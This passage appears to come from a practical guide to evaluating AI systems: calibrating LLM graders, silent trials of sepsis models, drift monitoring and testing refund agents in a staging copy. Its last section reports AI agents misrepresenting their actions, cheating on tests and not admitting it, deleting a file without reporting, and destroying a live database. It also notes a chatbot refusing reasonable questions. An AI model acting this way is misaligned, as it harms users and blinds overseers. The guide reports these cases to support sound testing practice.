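The office needs the fresh sample because agreement on the tuning sample usually overstates how well the grader will do on new summaries. Suppose a tenant writes "me and my three kids", the summary says "family of four", and the grader fails it for an invented number. The office adds an exception, and the grader now agrees with the caseworkers about that letter, but it may be no better at judging the next unusual one. Luck can also raise the score. If the office tries ten versions of the instructions on 50 summaries, and each version has a true accuracy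 of 85%, the best will score about 92% on average, assuming their errors are unrelated. On new summaries, its average would fall back to 85%. An office that uses the fresh sample to revise the instructions again needs another fresh sample.

The "family of four" problem is common in medicine. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a grader told to treat every statement that isn't in the source as a hallucination will flag legitimate clinical inferences and overstate the error rate.

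### When reviewers change their standards

Experts' labels can shift during calibration. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners create automatic checks for a system that extracted names from tweets. Two at first wanted to fail any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Others added requirements when they saw a new kind of bad output, and several wanted to change marks they had already given. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully define their criteria before they have judged some output.

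Later studies also found that evaluators' standards were unstable. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves, with control ideas to measure how much the raters' standards changed. The standards changed enough that a system tuned to the first wave's ratings might not keep its apparent improvement in the second. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on surface features such as an answer's length and number of references, and still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task.

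Some of this drift is learning. It becomes a problem when reviewers relax a rule because the system keeps breaking it, or when half of the labels follow an old rule and half a new one. One of Shankar's participants suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples first. The housing office could practice on its first 20 or 30 summaries, settle the rule, and only then label the calibration sample. It could also slip a few earlier summaries into later reviews to see whether caseworkers give them the same verdict. Facts, such as the court date in a letter, should stay fixed from the start.

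### Correcting the measured failure rate

The share of outputs that a grader flags is not the failure rate, because the grader misses some failures and flags some sound outputs. If the true failure rate is t, the flagged share is

sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the office's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of summaries. The estimated true rate is then half the flagged share:

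(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Out of 1,000 summaries, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound summaries | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 80 flags (40%) mark real failures. The share falls further when failures are rarer. The Mayo grader's flags were right 87% of the time in a test where more than a quarter of the assistant's answers were unsatisfactory. If only 1% had been unsatisfactory, the grader's flags would have been right about 14% of the time.

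*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper also warns that the corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the office measured specificity on 100 sound summaries and the grader left 95 unflagged, the true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The corrected failure rate would be nearly 8% if specificity were 98% and zero if it were 92%, and below that the formula gives a negative number. In one of the paper's examples, with a less accurate grader, it takes about 200 expert-labeled cases to narrow the range for the corrected rate to ten percentage points, however many outputs the grader scores.

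An organization with 200 labeled cases could just count the failures among them instead of using a grader. This would give a more precise failure rate than the grader in the housing office example, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, and none beat human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. Graders do better when they are accurate and failures are common, as at the Mayo Clinic.

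A grader that measures the failure rate poorly can still be good at finding failures. A caseworker who reads the 80 flagged summaries will see 32 real failures, compared with about three in 80 summaries picked at random. They would still miss the eight failures among the unflagged summaries.

The correction also becomes unreliable if the grader is weak or the organization reuses its calibration for a different system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the calibration about elevenfold. In one such comparison, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which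 was more accurate. An office choosing between two vendors therefore needs a labeled sample from each vendor's system.

### Errors that graders miss

Studies differ widely on how well AI graders agree with experts. Croxford and colleagues found agreement with doctors of 0.818, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models on German hospital documents and concluded that the models could not safely replace experts. The graders found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, depending on the model and its instructions. Replacing the expert panel with graders changed 57% of the ratings on a scale and the winner in 42% of the comparisons between two summaries.

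The tasks probably explain part of the difference. The Mayo grader could compare each answer with approved medical guidance, while some of Pakull's graders had to judge qualities such as whether a summary was succinct. Pakull and colleagues also used only models that a hospital could run on its own computers, which may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

Overall agreement can hide missed errors. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. In the cancer letters, the setup that found the most errors agreed least with the experts overall, most likely because it also flagged many sound passages. An organization should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately for each serious type of failure.

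Adapting a model for medicine does not guarantee a better grader. MedGemma, the grader that found only 13% of the errors in the cancer letters, was adapted this way. In Ghafouri's study, it also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five graders caught.

AI graders have particular trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight grader designs on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. The graders scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not produce a usable check for omissions.

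Listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one worked better, and should also work better for human reviewers. The best version still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. The lead author works for Composo, an AI company that may have a commercial interest in the problem, but the paper doesn't present the company's method as a solution.

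Reading the grader's reasons can expose some of its mistakes. Ghafouri examined 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the grader passed the work despite noting that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

### Related models and updates

A grader may favor output from its own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four freely downloadable families compare pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders. These models are old, and other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own output, but Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in its check, and an apparent preference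 in Ghafouri's data disappeared after accounting for the type of error.

Related models may also miss the same errors, which is a more serious problem for a pass/fail trial. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a GPT-based grader could approve errors in GPT-written text because neither model can identify them. The Mayo Clinic used the same model for its assistant and its grader, and the grader still caught 90% of the unsatisfactory answers. Using a grader from another model family is a sensible precaution, but measuring how much it misses requires the experts' labels. Adding more graders is a poor substitute for those labels. In Ghafouri's study, all six graders combined did only slightly better than the best one alone, because they mostly missed the same errors.

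Updating the model behind a grader can change its scores even if the instructions stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions put a third of the proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The updated Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each.

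An office can detect such changes by keeping its labeled sample and rerunning the grader on those saved outputs. If many verdicts change, the cause is the grader, since the outputs are the same. A few changes are normal. Ghafouri's graders repeated their verdicts only 93% of the time. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 runs on a fixed set of examples before switching to a new version. Vendors don't always announce updates, so the office should repeat the check from time to time.

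### The Verify AI case

In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Verify AI (not the AI Verify Foundation) made the most ambitious use of graders when it tested an insurer's road-safety chatbot. According to the foundation's case study, the firm used about 160,000 questions and attacks, far more than people could have reviewed. The firm could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved or how its safeguards worked, so it had to judge the chatbot by its answers alone. A grader compared the meaning of each answer with the chatbot's 200-page source document.

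The firm then used a statistical method to check the grader's reliability against human labels for some of the answers. The method was sequential, which generally means that testers examine results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough, so they need fewer human labels. The firm also chose the graders that gave the most consistent verdicts. The human labels were the more important safeguard, because consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, as the updated Mistral model shows.

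Verify AI concluded that graders were viable but needed additional checks to be reliable. It also found that many apparent errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions, which an overall accuracy score would have hidden. The case study doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so it is better evidence about how to check a grader than about how well this one worked. The project took about 8 hours of the insurer's time and 38 of the firm's, and using commercial models cost less than £1,000. That time commitment was manageable partly because the firm already had the expertise.

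### When simple rules work better

Verify AI checked the chatbot's citations with software that matched the text of each one against the correct citation, rather than with a grader. Shankar's participants also preferred code for checking formats, counts, and required or forbidden phrases, partly because they could read the code and see what it did. At Changi General Hospital, testers used short scripts to compare extracted facts with the right answers and to follow the medical guideline's decision tree.

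Ghafouri compared a set of fixed rules with the majority verdict of the six graders:

| Planted error | Found by rules | Found by most graders |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required lab test | 100% | 95% |
| Reported an action it had not taken | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported a value | 70% | 35% |
| Used the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Used the wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors, including types not listed | 71% | 87% |

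The rules didn't check medical codes, so they missed every error in them. Together, the rules and graders found 97% of the errors. The comparison somewhat favors the rules because the only correct runs Ghafouri used had already passed them, so the rules could not raise a false alarm.

The housing office could use a rule to flag any sum of money that appears in a summary but not in the letter. Someone in its IT department could write the rule in an afternoon, and an update to an AI model would not change it. The office would still need to test the rule on real letters, since it might treat "£1,200" and "1200 pounds" as different amounts. A rule can't judge whether a summary misrepresents a tenant's complaint, so a person or a grader needs to check that.

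### Whether a non-expert organization can do this unaided

An organization without AI expertise can supply the most important part of calibration, labels from its own subject experts, and can do the correction with a calculator. Finding enough failures to label is harder. If 4% of summaries are faulty, caseworkers would have to read about 1,250 to find 50 failures, which would take 125 hours at six minutes each. Even then, if the grader caught 40 of the 50, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Planting errors would save most of the reading, but the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

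The teams that succeeded at calibration had technical help. Mayo's team included specialists in AI and statistics, and Verify AI tests models professionally. Shankar's participants could all program, but when asked whether the finished checks matched their own judgments, their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. None of these studies tested whether a school or housing office could do the same work without technical help.

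For a trial of 300 outputs, an organization without AI staff would do better to read them all, because tuning and testing a grader properly would require labeling about that many. It could still run a grader over several thousand more outputs to look for failures, as long as a person checks each flag and nobody treats the unflagged outputs as safe. If it wants to report a failure rate from the grader's scores, or let the grader approve work that nobody reads, it should get outside help with calibrating it.

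## Checking a system against local data, before and after launch

A hospital has to check risk scores against what later happens to many of its patients, not just one. Someone with a 20% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will usually not develop it, so the score isn't wrong just because a patient never does. If a system does much worse over many patients than it did in the developer's tests, the cause may be a distribution shift, meaning that the hospital's data differ from the data used to develop the system.

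The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. Both versions give each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

### Two ways to measure a prediction

Developers often summarize the performance of a model like this with its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

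Nurses who answer the alerts will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis. That share depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is in that hospital. The AUROC doesn't account for the threshold, and a hospital can't tell from it how many alerts will be false.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies covering more than 920,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. The studies' eleven separate results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

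A shift in the patients is only one possible explanation. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that version 1 used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model may have partly repeated the doctor's judgment. They also suggest that nonclinical labels for sepsis contributed to the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's. A hospital comparing its own results with a vendor's should first ask what the vendor counted as a case.

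Buyers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every vendor's figure, because the size of the drop varies. Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in independent studies, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its model for predicting missed appointments scored 0.62 in two studies, against Epic's 0.77. Beyond Epic, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning models in which almost a quarter of the studies found a drop of more than 0.10 on external data.

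### The same model in four health systems

Version 2 did much better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four large US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the results largely supported the developer's claim on this measure.

To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at which the system would have flagged 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The last column below is a rough calculation from their results.

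| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 5% |

A threshold copied from another hospital would therefore work poorly. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but its staff would also have received many more false alerts.

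Positive predictive values don't transfer either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. A hospital can estimate its own figure from a model's sensitivity and specificity and its own rate of sepsis (the prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

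In Oregon, the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity in a small hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, only about 9% of the patients it flagged would develop sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases were counted as missed, the threshold of 14 would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

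These results probably reflect favorable conditions. The sites were large health systems with research staff, and each had tuned the model on its own past patients before launch. The thresholds still differed widely after tuning. The study can't show how the untuned model would have performed at the same sites.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did test the untuned version, at three hospitals around Boston. The model ran during 31,951 hospital visits without showing its scores to the clinical teams. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86.

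That analysis counted each visit once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It left out false alerts outside the eight-hour window for patients who later developed sepsis. When the researchers checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Only 4% of positive predictions were correct.

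Counting patients shows how many got a warning, while counting predictions is closer to what nurses will experience on a shift. If a vendor quotes only the AUROC per patient, a ward manager still needs the figure per prediction.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms triggered the mute, which then blocked later, correct alerts. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its test.

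The model's performance also differed greatly by age, which the overall figures don't show. Among patients over 69, it flagged nearly a third of those who did not develop sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those who did not develop sepsis but missed about two-thirds of those who did. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the estimate of missed cases is rough, but the same threshold clearly produced very different results in the two groups.

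### Running a silent trial

The Boston study was a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases but the people handling them don't see its output. If doctors saw the scores, they might treat flagged patients earlier and change the outcomes the hospital wants to compare with the scores. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) adds that a silent trial can help a hospital choose thresholds and see whether the system fits its workflow.

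A hospital could run one like this:

1. Test the system on past records, to find gross faults before connecting it to live data.
2. Write down what counts as a case, how far ahead the system must predict it, and what result would stop the launch.
3. Connect the system to live data, hide the output, and save every score with the time, the inputs and the software version.
4. Have someone who can't see the scores record what happened to each patient.
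5. Compare scores with outcomes, overall and for each important group, and count the alerts that each possible threshold would have produced per shift.
6. Look for the cause of any shortfall, fix it if possible, and repeat the trial on new patients.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends the same overall order of past records, then silent testing, then live use.

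*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that caught a complete failure. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from its original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. The team then ran it silently from August to December 2020, while doctors treated patients as usual and a separate research team recorded the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

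The new patients were younger than those in the original data, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Both are distribution shifts, and the team first tried to correct for them by giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. This raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low score was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on all the data so far and tested it in a second silent trial, where it scored about 0.91.

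During the failure, the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%. A hospital that checked only whether the model caught the children who needed surgery would have seen a perfect result. Anyone who counted the flags could have spotted the problem within days, without waiting to see who had surgery. Finding the cause was harder, even though this team had built the model. A hospital that bought such a product could have detected the failure but would probably have needed the vendor to explain it.

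Few published trials seem to be this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer described checking the output against what was clinically true on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The trials also focused less on how people would use the system and on consulting those it would affect. One of the reviewers says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

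Silent trials also work for generative AI. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, suggest having the system draft replies or summaries that nobody sees, then scoring them against a reference. The housing office could do the same with its letter-sorting program, letting it label every letter for a month while clerks sort the mail as usual. Staff could review each disagreement straight away, without waiting for outcomes. They should not assume that the clerk was right, because in one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, where AI and people extracted data for hospital quality reports, nearly half of the disagreements came from human errors.

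A silent trial cannot show how staff will react to the output. A nurse may ignore the twentieth false alert of the night, or a clerk may stop reading letters that the program has marked as routine. Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that testing whether a system improves outcomes requires a different kind of study, ideally one that randomly assigns its use.

### How much a small hospital can measure

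Small hospitals may not have enough cases for a proper silent trial. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They concluded that a local test needs at least 100 patients who had the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, 100 cases take

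100 / 0.02 = 5,000 encounters

A hospital with 2,500 encounters a year would need two years to collect 100 cases, or four years to collect 200. The vendor might replace the model in the meantime.

Stopping early leaves the result very uncertain. If the model catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is 39% to 78%, which is too wide for the hospital to tell a good model from a poor one. The figure of 100 is only a rule of thumb. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley and colleagues advise calculating the sample size for each model and setting, and warn that many published tests are too small to be reliable.

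Adjusting a model to local patients can take even more data. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a Tennessee network with one large city hospital and two smaller ones in mostly rural areas. All three used a model that predicts whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The researchers wanted to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its predictions so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% return. Under statistical guidelines, one of the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 patient records but had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 but had 905.

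Pooling the records of all three hospitals didn't solve the problem, because the city hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the data and the pooled adjustment was almost the same as its own. A head office's adjustment may therefore do little for a rural hospital. Using only local records brought the predictions closer to the truth on average but made them less stable. Reusing the same records until there were enough worked for the larger of the two small hospitals but not for the smallest.

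A small hospital can avoid the two-year wait by taking 100 sepsis cases from past years, adding a few hundred patients without sepsis, and asking the vendor to run the model on their records. This gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which the hospital can use in the formula above to estimate how many of its alerts would be right. The records must show only what staff knew at the time. Otherwise the model may receive test results that arrived after the diagnosis.

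Some checks don't require outcome data. The share of visits flagged at the threshold for 60% sensitivity ranged from about 5% to 19% across the four large systems. A small hospital could measure its own share within a week or two and decide whether its nurses could handle that many flagged visits. It could also look for blank fields, impossible values and groups of patients who all get the same score. These checks would have exposed Toronto's problem with the image files, but they wouldn't reveal a model that flags a reasonable number of patients but picks the wrong ones.

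### What changes after launch

Even a good result before launch eventually goes out of date. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found many sources of drift, including new laboratory tests, different scanners and the COVID-19 pandemic. In one study, the overall performance figures barely changed despite important changes in the data. In another, a model still ranked patients fairly well, but its estimates of their risk became less accurate.

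Outcomes often arrive too late to serve as a warning. A hospital can't check a prediction of 30-day readmission for at least 30 days, and a misfiled letter may not lead to an eviction for months. The deployer has to watch for earlier signs, such as missing data or a jump in the number of alerts.

Once staff start acting on the alerts, the outcomes become harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent ten of those cases. The records then show only 15 cases, so the alerts' positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 25% to 15%, when the drop was caused by the early treatment they prompted. A model retrained on these records could learn that patients like those ten are at low risk.

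Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, making the flagged patient more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that the overall rate of sepsis had not changed after launch. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals relied on them.

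Where it is safe, a deployer can get cleaner data by checking some cases independently of the system. The housing office could have a caseworker sort 50 randomly chosen letters every week without seeing the program's labels. That works because the right label for a letter doesn't depend on what the program did with it. This is harder for hospitals, which can't withhold sepsis treatment to see whether an alert was correct. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest that, if a randomized trial isn't possible, hospitals compare wards that start using a system at different times.

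### Control charts

A control chart helps staff tell real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measure over time between two limits, and staff investigate when a point falls outside them. For a rate p measured on n cases, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the housing office receives 200 letters a week and the program normally marks 10% of them urgent. The limits are 3.6% and 16.4%, so anything from 8 to 32 urgent letters is ordinary variation. If the program marks 40 letters urgent one week, someone should find out why. The cause might be a wave of evictions, a redesigned form or a fault in the program.

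The office could use a second chart for the errors in its weekly sample of 50 letters. If the normal error rate is 4%, seven or more errors in a week would fall outside the limits. At that rate, this would happen by chance about once in five years. But if the error rate doubled to 8%, the chart would have a 10% chance of showing it in any one week, so the office would wait ten weeks on average for a signal. To react sooner, it could check more letters each week or accept more false alarms.

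Other measures are nearly useless for monitoring when there are few cases. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan in which a hospital reviews the model's AUROC every quarter and revalidates the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72. The small hospital above would see about 12 sepsis cases a quarter. Even if the model's true AUROC stayed at 0.80, the measured figure would fall below 0.72 by chance in about one of every seven quarters.

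*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of 25 earlier reviews. It found that experts consistently recommend monitoring after launch, but that the thresholds for action and the responses to a warning are poorly standardized.

### Retesting after an update

A vendor can also change the system while the cases stay the same. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, hospitals used alert thresholds of 5, 6 or 8 for version 1 of the sepsis model. With version 2, thresholds of 14 to 37 caught 60% of cases. A hospital that installed version 2 and kept a threshold of 6 would have sent its staff far too many alerts, even though the new model was better.

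Products built on large language models may change more often, sometimes without notice. The deployer can keep a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers and rerun the test every month or so and after every known update. The housing office might keep 100 letters, including some in Somali, several with court dates, and every letter the program has misfiled.

Staff should compare the results letter by letter. Both versions might get 95 letters right, but the new one might fail on five eviction letters that the old one handled correctly. If eight letters go from right to wrong and only one goes from wrong to right, the update has probably made the program worse, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Before making this comparison, the office should run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any update.

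A fixed test set and a control chart detect different problems. If the chart shows a jump in errors but the program still gets the same test letters right, the incoming mail has probably changed. If the program starts to fail on the test letters, the system itself has changed. The set will gradually go out of date, so the office should add recent letters and correct any answers that a new law has made wrong. It should also avoid giving the vendor the whole set.

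There is little direct evidence for this method in language model products. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, including some on language models, but classed those as evidence about safety before launch, not about monitoring in routine use. Published tests of other AI products often can't help a buyer compare versions. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of AI for eye images reported which version of the model they had tested.

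### Whether every site should keep testing

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that every site should test a model before using it and regularly afterward. People in medicine usually trust a model after external validation, a test on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. The researchers object that passing this test at one or two other hospitals shows little about how the model will perform at the next one, particularly if it uses information about how a hospital delivers care. They would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also note that Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by offering to tune it for each hospital, which amounts to giving up on one model that works everywhere.

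Wong and colleagues' results support this argument, because the same product needed very different thresholds at four sites, and nobody could have determined the right threshold for each by testing the product at a fifth.

The main objection to local checks is that many sites lack the resources for them. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural facilities often lack the technical equipment, dedicated staff and number of patients needed to validate AI. El Arab and colleagues found that the ability to keep monitoring a system also varied widely between organizations. Youssef and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. But at the smallest hospital in Brown and colleagues' study, 905 records were too few for recalibration, even after the researchers reused them.

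The disagreement is partly about how much a local test has to achieve. A rural hospital can't measure an AUROC precisely every quarter, but it can count alerts, look for missing data and rerun a fixed set of cases after an update. For checks it can't do alone, it could share data or testing with similar hospitals. If neither is possible, it can limit the system to uses where a wrong prediction does little harm.

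External validation can also rule out bad products, a use that Youssef and colleagues underrate. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025. By then, independent studies at other hospitals had repeatedly found that it performed poorly, so even a hospital too small to run its own test had good reason to stop relying on it.

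## Testing what AI agents do

An AI agent can send a payment or delete a record before anyone reads its output, whereas a risk score or a draft summary does no harm until somebody relies on it. A shop that tests a refund agent only by reading its replies to customers could miss a harmful payment, because the money moves through the payment system and the reply is only the agent's description of what happened.

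An agent's account of what it did can be false. In Huyut's simulated bank, some agents told customers they could not process a withdrawal that they had just processed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. An agent can also fail to report damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

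### Listing the actions

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Staff can start by listing everything the agent's account allows it to do, which may be far more than the job needs, and sorting the list by whether they could undo each action:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Permission after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo, but the agent sees personal data | Allow |
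| Add a note to an order | Yes | Allow |
| Cancel an order | Only until someone else buys the item | Ask a person |
| Refund a card | Only if the customer agrees to pay again | Ask a person |
| Email a customer | No | Ask a person |
| Delete a customer's record | Only from a backup | Remove from the agent's account |

The shop should enforce these limits through the agent's account and the payment system, because agents don't always follow written instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking puzzles. Listing the forbidden shortcuts and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Refund requests are very different from hacking puzzles, so the rates don't carry over, but the shop has no reason to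 assume that a written ban will always work.

Limits on single actions can also leave gaps. If the agent may refund up to £100 without approval, it could still refund £150 on one order by making two refunds of £75. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The shop could close this gap by applying the limit to the total refunded on each order.

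### Running past requests in a staging copy

A staging copy is a working copy of the deployer's systems in which actions have no real effect. The shop could copy its order database, replace the customers' details with invented ones, connect the agent to a test version of the payment system, and send all outgoing email to an inbox that only staff can see. A small shop would probably need its software supplier to set this up.

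The copy has to be completely separate from the live system. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Before the first run, someone should search the copy for passwords and access keys, replace them with ones that work only in the copy, and confirm that the agent's account can't open the live database.

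Staff can then take 30 past refund requests, write down what should change in the records for each one, and run the agent on them. They should check their answers before the run, because an agent that seems to fail may be right and the written answer wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a well-known set of customer-service tasks but left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

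For each request, the shop saves a copy of the records, runs the agent, saves another copy, and lists every difference. Suppose a customer paid £80 for two lamps and one arrived broken. The agent replies that it has refunded the broken lamp and apologizes for the trouble. The records might show this:

| Record | Before | After | What should be there |
|---|---|---|---|
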